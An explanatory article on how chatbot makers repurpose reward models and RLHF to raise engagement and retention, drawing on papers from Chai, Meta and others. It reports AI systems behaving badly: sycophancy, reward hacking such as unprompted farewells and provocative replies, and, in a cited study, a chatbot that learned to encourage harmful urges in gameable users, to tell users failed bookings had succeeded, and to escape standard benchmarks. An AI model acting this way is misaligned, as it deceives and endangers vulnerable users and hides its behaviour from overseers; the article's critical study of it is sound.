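# How alignment techniques are repurposed to increase chatbot engagement and retention

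## How chatbots are trained and measured, and what counts as repurposing

Alignment techniques are methods for getting an AI system to behave as people want it to, which includes following instructions, telling the truth and avoiding harm. Companies that build chatbots rely on them heavily. Many of the techniques depend on a *reward model*, a program that takes in a conversation and a possible reply and returns a number for how good the reply is. The reward model learns what counts as good from labels, which are records of which replies did well. The same training code can therefore push a chatbot towards helping users or towards keeping them typing, depending on which of these the labels record. This means a company can use a method for serving users to raise its own usage figures, and an outsider who saw only the code could not tell.

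### From predicting text to choosing replies

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the whole training process. A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, is first trained to predict text. The textbook's online edition, the RLHF Book, gives the example of a raw model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy instead of answering. Developers correct this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that later systems extended. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers to some 13,000 prompts.

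Imitation is limited because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one, so the next stage uses comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though it was unclear how to write a scoring rule for that by hand. Training on judgements or behaviour that supposedly show what people prefer is called *preference learning*.

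Suppose a user, Ruth, asks a chatbot for the fourth evening in a row why a man she is seeing takes so long to text back. The chatbot drafts two replies. In reply A, it tells her that he is probably busy and that she shouldn't worry. In reply B, it points out that she has asked this four nights in a row and asks what keeps her from raising it with him. This example is adapted from *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that providers should offer a chatbot mode that serves long-term wellbeing.

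The reward model gives each reply a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and converts the gap between them into a probability with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted chance that A wins is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction because, as Lambert notes, only differences matter.

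Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. For each pair it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If A is labeled the winner, the loss is 0.31 and the correction is slight. If B is labeled the winner, the loss is 1.31, and training raises B's score and lowers A's with a correction nearly three times as large. That label is the only information about Ruth in the formula. In the OpenAI work, labelers ranked four to nine replies at a time, giving up to 36 pairs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the labels were noisy even among people with shared instructions.

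With a reward model in hand, the company can train the chatbot itself. In reinforcement learning the chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. With human judgements as the source of the scores, the process is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Pushed hard enough, it turns up replies that score well for bad reasons, such as length or a confident tone, which is one form of *reward hacking*: raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to stand for. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

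$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the chatbot under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the version it started from. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two versions' probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Suppose the starting model would give Ruth reply A 30% of the time and reply B 70%. The best trade-off multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Reply A rises to 41% with $\beta = 2$ and to 76% with $\beta = 0.5$. If the two scores were swapped, reply B would rise to about 95% with $\beta = 0.5$. The penalty therefore limits how far the chatbot moves, but not in which direction. It helps against a reward model's quirks but does little when the reward measures the wrong thing.

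A company can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts $N$ replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one, $\arg\max_j r_j$. If A turns up in 30% of drafts and outscores B, Ruth sees A with probability $1 - 0.7^N$, which is 76% with four drafts and 94% with eight. The developers of Chai, a companion app (a product built around a continuing relationship with an AI character), used this kind of selection with a reward model trained on what users did. Lambert describes a related method, rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune the chatbot on the highest-scoring drafts. Best-of-N selection is worth an auditor's attention because a new reward model immediately affects which replies users see but doesn't change the chatbot's parameters.

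Training has since grown longer, and by 2026, according to the RLHF Book, leading models go through many rounds of it, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference learning still mostly determines style and tone, so it remains the part that deserves the most attention in a product that people talk to about their lives.

Paid raters often pick the winner in each pair, but products also gather choices from their users, Lambert notes, through thumbs-up buttons and side-by-side replies. They can also log *user signals*, things people do in the product, such as replying, reacting or coming back. Small differences in how developers interpret these signals matter a good deal. *WildReward* (2026), which learns reward models from real conversations, treats "Okay, next question" as neutral, though the labeller may adjust the mark for the quality of the reply. It counts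 engagement as positive only when the user clearly approves as well as taking a further step, and it reserves the top mark for explicit satisfaction. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a looser signal among several others. They trained a model to predict whether the user would continue within ten minutes, reasoning that continuing indicates engaging and satisfactory content. If Ruth answers reply A within ten minutes with "But then why was he online?", her message would be neutral under the first rule but a success under the second.

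### Engagement, retention, satisfaction and wellbeing

*Engagement* is how much people use a product, in messages, minutes or sessions. Nie and colleagues split it in two. Their *breadth* metric takes the share of periods in which each user was active, $\bar{Y}_i$, and averages it over all $n$ users. Their *depth* metric takes each user's total use, $S_i$, and averages it over only those who used the product at all:

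$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(S_i > 0)}$$

They measure both breadth and depth with A/B tests, experiments that randomly give users different versions of a product and compare the results. A user who never opens the app during the test lowers breadth but isn't counted in depth, so a version that drives away light users can increase measured depth.

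*Retention* is the share of users who are still active, or come back, a set time after first use, such as on day 30. *Satisfaction* is how much users say they like a reply or a product. *Wellbeing* is how well a user's life goes. For chatbots, Anderson and colleagues define it as how much an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, beyond any lift in mood. They cite delayed signs such as less regret and progress towards goals.

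Ruth's month could go two ways, with invented numbers:

| | Reply A every evening | Reply B on the fourth evening |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 30 evenings, 600 messages | 4 evenings, 70 messages |
| Retention at day 30 | Retained | Lost |
| Satisfaction | Thumbs up most nights | Thumbs down, then silence |
| Wellbeing | Still doesn't know where she stands | Asked him, got an answer, moved on |

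Satisfaction can also differ from engagement. After three weeks Ruth may rate the app poorly and still open it every night, much as a smoker can despise the habit and keep smoking. Sometimes all the measures rise together, as when someone practises Spanish with a chatbot each evening, enjoys it and learns the language. High engagement is therefore not evidence of harm by itself, but problems start when a company treats it as evidence of benefit.

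Companies often use engagement as a stand-in for wellbeing because it is easier to measure. A reply from Ruth arrives within seconds, in every conversation, at no cost. Evidence of whether she was better off arrives weeks later, if anyone asks. Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, in which training tends to rely on frequent, available signals when the outcome is late and sparse. There are instruments for measuring the slower outcome, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which dates from 1985, but following users up raises worries about privacy and about who decides what a good life is. These seem like good reasons to be careful about using wellbeing scores as a training target, but they don't make minutes of use a better measure of wellbeing.

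### What counts as repurposing

*Repurposing* means changing a tool's objective, or the action its output triggers, so that it serves usage or company revenue instead of the user's welfare. This change can happen in four places.

The labels can change. A company that used to ask raters which reply is more helpful may start asking which is more engaging. The weights given to each score in a combined reward can also change. Suppose the reward is $w_h h + w_c c$, where $h$ scores help and $c$ scores the chance that the user continues. If reply A gets $h=0, c=1$ and reply B gets $h=1, c=0$, then A gets the higher reward whenever $w_c$ exceeds $w_h$, even if the labels and both reward models are unchanged. The action that follows a score can change too. A company may use an emotion classifier, which estimates a user's mood or distress from what they write, to decide when to offer a helpline or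 when to offer a subscription. The measure that decides release can also change. A company may train two versions only for helpfulness and then release whichever got more messages in a week-long test.

Sometimes a company deliberately converts a tool that serves users because it sees that the tool would also raise retention. Repurposing can also happen through drift, which is harder to spot because no one has to decide on a new objective. One team adds a signal because users seem to like the results, another sets a retention goal, and after a year of steps that each seemed sensible, the product rewards something nobody would have approved at the start. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model looks more like drift than deliberate conversion. The updated model was strikingly sycophantic (given to agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). OpenAI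 had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which a former employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* said it had not done before.

Other products never had a welfare objective. Nie and colleagues set out to improve engagement breadth and depth, and they used nearly the whole alignment toolkit to do it: supervised fine-tuning, raters who ranked pairs of replies by "engaging-ness", Bradley–Terry reward models, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Seven of the eight models they deployed after launch beat the baseline in A/B tests, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. During the project, the share of replies that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and the team kept the safety standards of Llama 3.1, its starting model. A system can therefore become better aligned, in the ordinary sense of following instructions, while its developers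 optimise it for engagement.

The word "repurposed" is largely inaccurate as history, because preference learning always served product quality as well as safety. Its central formula is older than either use in chatbots. Ouyang and colleagues remark in a footnote that companies already commonly fine-tuned models on human data to make them perform well on their own use cases. They also anticipated that a customer might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, "which is not necessarily what end-users want". Not everyone on the safety side treated the method as theirs, either. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay by a researcher who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defends that work but argues that readers should reject any vague association between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment.

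Only a claim about objectives survives the objection, because it doesn't depend on where the methods came from. If a tool first served users and was later used to raise usage figures, "repurposed" describes the tool, and one can ask when the change came and at which of the four places. If a product was aimed at engagement from the start, the word fits only the methods. Christiano and colleagues presented their method as a step towards resolving the mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, so a company that applies it to session length is using it for a different purpose. This second sense is weaker and doesn't imply that anyone broke a promise.

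### Documented, reported, inferred

Evidence that a company has done any of this comes in three grades. The best, *documented by the company*, is a paper, post-mortem or filing in which the company states what it optimised. The Meta paper is an example, and it establishes what the labels were and which measure Meta used to judge success. This kind of evidence is selective because companies choose what to publish.

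Evidence *reported by journalists* can include what companies leave out, such as internal targets or the experience of particular users, but it is only as reliable as the reporter's sources. Anderson and colleagues draw on a TechCrunch account of a user whose speculative late-night chat turned into days of continuous conversation, while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. Such an account can establish what happened to one person, but it is weak evidence of how often such things happen, and weaker evidence of why the chatbot was built to answer as it did.

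The third grade is evidence *inferred from a product's behaviour*. Researchers can test a chatbot from outside and count, for example, how often it endorses a questionable view of events; Anderson and colleagues cite work that found rates well above those of human respondents. Such counts don't establish the company's motive. Lambert points out that raters tend to favour agreement, often in ways that no labelling instruction anticipates. A company could therefore end up with a flattering chatbot without ever having looked at its retention figures. Finding out whether it trained the chatbot to flatter users for the sake of retention takes the company's records, or someone who has seen them.

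## Training reward models on what users do

A company with a popular chatbot can use its logs in place of some paid ratings, because they record which replies users answered, regenerated or marked with an emoji. The makers of Chai and a team at Meta have each published a detailed account of training on such logs. Both teams adopted the method OpenAI had used to make its models more helpful, but their chatbots changed in nearly opposite directions because the teams had trained their reward models to predict different things.

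Logs need a slightly different formula from the one for raters. A rater compares two replies to the same message, whereas a log usually holds one reply and what the user did next, so there is no rejected reply to compare it with. Developers therefore train the reward model as a yes-or-no classifier. It estimates the probability $p$ that the user will do a certain thing, such as write back, and training minimises

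$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the user did it and 0 if not. If the model gives a reply an 80% chance of an answer and the user answers, the loss is 0.22. If the user leaves, the loss is 1.61, and training pushes the estimate down.

Such a label is hard to interpret. A user may stop writing because a reply annoyed her or because her bus came, and the log looks the same either way. In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy developers lose by working without pairs. They took a public set of paired judgements, randomly discarded one reply from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a model trained on whole pairs. This suggests that the formula works well without pairs, but the labels still came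 from people whose job was to pick the better reply. The test therefore doesn't show whether a user who stops writing is judging the reply at all.

### Chai: did the user write back?

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) follows the three training stages of InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that Ouyang and colleagues described. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had led to bland replies. They then trained a reward model, usually a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, on what Chai's users did. For the last stage they used best-of-N selection, which left the chatbot's own parameters unchanged. These models are tiny by current standards, so the paper is mostly of historical interest.

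The more important change was that Irvine and colleagues took their labels from three things users did in the app. They argued that ranking tens of thousands of replies by hand is slow and expensive, and that raters find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is. On its blog, Chai Research went further and called manual labels for this purpose inaccurate and biased.

One was carrying on. If a user keeps talking, the team reasoned, the earlier replies were probably interesting and the last few probably weren't. In a conversation with $T$ replies, reply $i$ gets the label

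$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le T-K \\ 0 & \text{if } i > T-K \end{cases}$$

so the last $K$ replies get 0. With $K=1$, a reply counts as engaging if the user writes back at all. Another label came from a button that regenerates a reply: replies that users regenerated get 0 and all others get 1. Finally, the app asks for a rating of one to four stars on about 5% of replies, and a rated reply gets 1 if it reaches a chosen number of stars.

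Suppose the chatbot sends Ruth five replies. After the fifth, she closes the app and calls the man she is seeing.

| Reply | Continued ($K=1$) | Continued ($K=2$) | Not regenerated | Four stars | Continued ($K=2$) and not regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks about her evening | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 2. Sympathises; she gives it four stars | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Gets his name wrong; she regenerates it | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
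| 4. Asks what she would like to say to him | 1 | 0 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 5. Suggests she say it tonight | 0 | 0 | 1 | none | 0 |

With $K=2$, the two replies that helped Ruth most count as failures, and the botched third reply counts as a success. The rule cannot distinguish a user who leaves satisfied from one who leaves bored. It also gives 0 to a polite reply to "good night" when the user then goes to bed, because that reply is the last in the conversation. The regeneration label rates Ruth's conversation more fairly, because it penalises only the reply she rejected.

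Once trained, the classifier scores each of four drafts in light of the recent conversation. If the drafts score 0.58, 0.66, 0.49 and 0.81, Ruth sees the fourth. If drafts are independent, the best of $N$ falls on average at the $N/(N+1)$ point in the chatbot's own distribution of scores, which is the 80th percentile for four drafts and the 94th for sixteen. Going from four drafts to eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, and going from four to sixteen by 13.6%. The team stayed with four because each doubling also doubled the computation needed for a reply, and slower replies shortened conversations, by 3% for an artificial delay of one second and 6% for two.

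Irvine and colleagues report that their reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Their abstract presents the higher retention as a result of the longer conversations, which is misleading because the two figures come from different tests. Most of the conversation-length tests ran for about twelve hours. The retention test followed new users for thirty days, with a separate group for each reward model and one group without a reward model.

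| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative gains. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have stayed to day 30, a 30.3% gain means about 130 stay.

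The reward model aimed most directly at long conversations did worst on retention. One that predicted whether users would regenerate a reply barely lengthened conversations but doubled the retention gain. The most likely explanation is that people return to a chatbot that gives them fewer bad replies, and that a reply can draw another message without being good. The star ratings also suggest that avoiding poor replies mattered more than producing excellent ones. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted whether it would get the full four lengthened them by only 1.2%.

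This is mildly good news because it gives a company that cares about retention a commercial reason to look at quality. The evidence for adding the continuation label is much weaker, since the combined model beat the regeneration model by 5.6 points, less than the combined uncertainty of about 6.4. Irvine and colleagues also did not measure whether the people who stayed were better off for it.

The averages leave out the longest conversations, which are the ones it would be most useful to know about. On 25 October 2022 Chai hosted 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (about 6,400) ran past 500 messages and 0.1% (about 530) past 5,000. A sample average doesn't converge with a tail that long, so the team averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. That is statistically sensible, but the reported gains therefore don't show how the reward model affected the heaviest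 use. The same data has a spike at 70 messages, which was the daily limit for people who didn't pay. A label that rewards longer conversations would bring more users to the point where they have to pay to continue.

The paper is unpolished. It has an "X" in place of a few numbers, and the labelling formula, as printed, puts one reply in both groups. Still, it is a company's own description of what it optimised, so there is little doubt about the objective.

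Such labels appeal to companies because there are so many of them. According to Chai Research, its app was serving over 70 million replies a day, of which users regenerated about 20%, edited 3% and rated 1%. That amounts to about 14 million regenerations, 2.1 million edits and 700,000 star ratings a day, in addition to about 6 million conversation endings. By comparison, OpenAI's labelers had ranked replies to about 33,000 prompts in total. Irvine and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training rows added roughly 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, with no sign of levelling off.

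Chai still describes the same aim. Chai Research's *Applied Research* page lists RLHF, rejection sampling, reward models and DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model), and ties progress in the AI to "metrics such as monetization and engagement". The company's news page announces large-scale reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, and describes a talk about its RLHF models as being about "optimizing for user retention". That model is more than 250 times the size of the chatbot in the 2023 paper, and Chai now retrains the chatbot as well as choosing among its drafts. These pages do not establish which labels Chai uses today.

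Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, said in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, that Chai generates sixteen drafts for each reply. He said a reward model can start by predicting whether the user will respond, since there is no point in sending a draft that won't get a response. He also said that nobody used the bots he had built for news and recipes. Then his sister built a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users spending an average of 20 minutes on it, which showed that people wanted such a bot but not whether it helped them.

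### Meta: did the user send a heart?

Han and colleagues make a similar complaint about raters, who follow researchers' guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. Their product, though, was Meta AI, a general assistant. They kept one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, both of which learned from expert raters, and added a third that predicted whether a user would react to a reply with a heart.

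The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They used retention to check the correlation, counting users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after first use. They fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome to other quantities, and controlled for how many prompts and image requests each person made on the first day. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on day one was associated with 8% higher odds of coming back. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

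The effect is small. If 40% of users return, 8% higher odds would mean that about 42% do. It is also only a correlation, and people who already like chatting with an AI may both send hearts and come back. A more serious worry is that the evidence that hearts track satisfaction is their correlation with retention. A company that picks hearts for this reason has picked an engagement signal, even though a heart looks like a compliment. Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts are a proxy and say they don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. They add that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes".

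Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of replies, so the team raised the share to 10% in its training set of one million examples. Each example included up to ten turns of the conversation. The resulting classifier, built on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, ranked a random hearted reply above a random unhearted one about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and the team concluded that it would probably be useful only for tone and style.

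They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much training pushed towards each goal, and the rewards were not added together for each reply.

| Version | Weights (helpfulness / safety / hearts) | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
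|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

In a live A/B test, hearts rose by 9.7% for the moderate version and by 28% for the aggressive one. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million prompts (0.1%) to 1,280 (0.128%), or about one extra heart for every 3,600 replies. The 95% confidence interval for the aggressive version is 187 to 374 extra hearts per million prompts, so the effect is real. For the moderate version it is 7 to 187, which barely excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send dozens.

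The loss of helpfulness, by contrast, affected every reply. Han and colleagues put it at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score would shrink the 16% loss to 0.2% without changing the replies. The differences between scores are meaningful, however. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 implies that a rater would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, and the moderate version's gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. This reading is rough, since it treats average scores as if they belonged to a typical pair of replies, but it suggests a noticeable loss for the aggressive version and a slight one for the moderate version. The paper's introduction reports up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the 28%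 comes from the aggressive version, and the claim about helpfulness fits the moderate version much better.

The heart classifier also gave low scores to valid refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing was right. The team tried to filter out the examples responsible, but this made only a marginal difference. They left the data mostly as it was and relied on the separate safety reward to correct for this bias. The rise in violations from 11.4% to nearly 13% suggests that the safety reward didn't fully compensate.

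Users would have noticed the change in tone most. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant also began to say goodbye. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart, because people often send one as they leave. Training on this correlation reinforced the farewells, a clear case of reward hacking. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and a high-scoring reply thanked them for the chat and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

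Han and colleagues suggest using the same classifier to decide which models to release. They took ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained directly on hearts, and scored each one's replies to 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rate measured in A/B tests. Meta could therefore block a version predicted to lower the heart rate before releasing it to any users. Han and colleagues propose using the classifier this way only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because alone it would give too much weight to positive tone.

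That caution is justified because the correlation comes from models that had not trained against the score, and it is less exact for those that had. The moderate version's average score rose by 18% and its hearts by 9.7%, while the aggressive version's score rose by 33% and its hearts by 28%. The versions still ranked in the same order by score as by hearts. But a version that correctly refused more requests would tend to score worse, so a gate of this kind could count against a safety improvement.

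Meta is a better example of repurposing than Chai. Chai aimed for engagement from the start, so it put the methods to a new use but kept the same goal. Meta AI already had rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the team gave part of the training to a signal it had chosen partly because it was linked to retention. The team did this with the stated aim of satisfying users.

### Why the two signals pull apart

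Chai's continuation label gives 0 to the last reply in a conversation, but users often give that reply a heart. A farewell is therefore about the worst reply a chatbot can write under Chai's label and one of the best under hearts, though neither team set out to teach its model anything about endings.

There is some second-hand evidence that the continuation signal produces the opposite habit to Meta's. VoiceRank's summary of a sponsored podcast with Beauchamp and two Chai engineers mentions a discussion of what happens when developers train an AI to maximise engagement and it starts ending every message with a question. The summary is undated and doesn't establish that Chai's own models did this. However, one would expect this habit from the label, because a question is the easiest way to get another message.

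An older experiment gives firmer evidence because it compared several signals on the same chatbot. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) used 3.1 million replies from Meta's BlenderBot, a public research chatbot. For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier, had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies and kept the one the classifier scored highest. They then used GPT-3.5 to check the chosen replies for faults, and it agreed with the researchers' own judgments more than 90% of the time.

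Without any such signal, 17% of replies were controversial and 9% unfriendly. When the classifier predicted whether the user would reply at all, which is Chai's label with $K=1$, those shares rose to 24.5% and 12.5%. When it predicted a joyful answer of at least five words, they fell to 8.5% and 6%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first classifier favoured provocative replies because people find it hard not to answer them. Crowdworkers preferred the original chatbot's replies slightly more often than the ones this classifier favoured. With the joy signal, they preferred the new replies by 9.5 points.

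All the shares are multiples of half a percentage point, which fits samples of 200 replies. At that size, the rise in unfriendly replies could easily be chance, and the rise in controversial ones is borderline. The gap between 24.5% and 8.5% is too large to explain by chance. Pang and colleagues also point out that fewer controversial replies aren't always better, since a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

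The joy signal and Meta's hearts are both positive feedback, but they had opposite effects on questions. With the joy signal, replies that sought information rose from 32.5% to 49%, whereas Meta's assistant asked fewer follow-up questions. The difference probably comes from when users can give each signal. Joy had to appear in the user's next message, which a question helps to bring about, while a user can put a heart on a reply and leave. To predict what a feedback signal will do to a chatbot, one therefore needs to know whether the user has to stay in the conversation to give it, as well as whether it is positive.

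Rewarding hearts led to shorter exchanges, but that doesn't make it the humane choice, because an assistant that says goodbye to someone who has just said hello isn't respecting their time. Han and colleagues propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which would remove the misplaced farewells and leave the cheerful tone in place.

Nie and colleagues on Meta's companion team later found the same bias. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained on this signal learns to flatter. Users also tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, which favoured long answers over useful questions. The team decided that models of user signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, and its main reward still came from raters. It used two of the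 models, one predicting whether the user would continue the conversation and one predicting a thumbs-up, only as extra scores when picking good replies for later fine-tuning.

Nie and colleagues' twelfth model beat the previous one 70.7% of the time according to the reward model trained on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time according to the one trained on internal conversations. With real users, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and from then on aimed to keep the win rate below 65%. Here the precaution protected engagement, but a developer of a medical chatbot would do well to copy it too.

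### What other companies have published

Other makers of companion apps have disclosed much less. MiniMax describes the role-play model behind its apps Talkie and Xingye, and writes that its most valuable insights over three years have come from user behaviour that reflects people's "real needs". It says people rarely state what pace they want from a story, so the model has to infer it from context. This seems reasonable for a story, since a reader who keeps skipping ahead probably wants a faster plot. It is a much bigger assumption when the user is lonely, because the same reasoning would treat Ruth's four evenings of asking about the same man as evidence that she needs a fifth.

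Character.AI, one of the largest companion apps, said on its blog that it had tuned new models for coherence, novelty and emotional intelligence, and that engagement had risen notably, according to *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025). This rise doesn't establish that engagement was the training target, because better stories would also increase engagement.

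*Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, a practitioners' blog post that doesn't identify a product, gives the most explicit description of training for retention. It describes reward models that predict how many more turns a conversation will have and whether the user will return the next day or week. The post calls rewards based on retention experimental, and it is weak evidence of what any particular company does. It also describes combining several rewards, with weights learned from old logs to maximise a business measure such as seven-day retention. Meta's team chose its weights of 0.1 and 0.3 by hand and could check how each affected helpfulness. When weights are learned, the fitting procedure sets the trade-off, so nobody has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for retention.

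## Rewarding models for approval, clicks and sales

A company can reward a model for something closer to the company's goals than a reply or a heart, such as a satisfied rating, a click on an ad or a sale. These signals all come from people, who can be mistaken, hurried or easy to persuade. A model can therefore earn a high reward by giving people something they have good reason to like, or by winning their approval without giving them such a reason. The training formulas don't distinguish between the two, so training reinforces whichever scores better.

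### Approval from users who can be swayed

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how a chatbot changes when some users reward harmful replies. The baseline was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training kept it well behaved in nearly all the test situations. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from one to ten. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and used the new version to generate the next round. Their training method, KTO, doesn't need good and bad examples to be paired.

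Some of the simulated users described a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence, and gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged it. Others were undecided about a risky step, and those who took it had a good time and rated later replies more generously. A third group asked political questions and liked replies that agreed with them. The rest wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed and only the chatbot could see the error message.

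Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her she was only borrowing. When the tool failed in the booking conversations, the chatbot told users the booking had gone through, carried on as if nothing had failed, or questioned whether they should make the trip at all.

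It is not very surprising that a chatbot becomes harmful when every user rewards harm. The more important experiment made only some users with harmful urges "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those in a chatbot's memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving the others appropriate advice.

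Some arithmetic explains why such a small group is enough. Let $q$ be the probability, given what the chatbot can see, that a user is gameable. Suppose a harmful reply gains $g$ in reward with a gameable user and loses $l$ with anyone else. It pays on average when

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If $g$ and $l$ are equal, the harmful reply has the higher expected reward only when $q$ exceeds one half. The rarity of gameable users protects them only if the chatbot can't identify them. With no information about its users, the chatbot starts from $q = 0.02$, so it gets more reward by behaving well with everyone. Suppose, though, that a certain phrase appears in the notes of 90% of gameable users and 1% of the rest. For a user whose notes contain it, $q$ rises to $0.018/(0.018+0.0098)$, or about 65%, and the harmful reply has the higher expected reward.

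The cue doesn't have to be related to vulnerability. In a follow-up test, the only cue was favourite colour, with gameable users liking red and the others blue. The chatbot learned this cue faster than it had learned to use gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" made the original model more careful. In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. In any product with a memory, notes that help a chatbot suit its advice to a user also help it learn which users will reward bad advice.

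Ordinary testing is likely to miss harmful behavior aimed only at gameable users. If 2% of users are gameable and all of them get harmful replies, a random sample of 200 conversations contains about four bad ones. A standard benchmark may elicit none, because it lacks the cues that trigger them. Williams and colleagues tested their models on public sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks and often found little or no change. The model trained with 2% gameable users had scores indistinguishable from the original model's.

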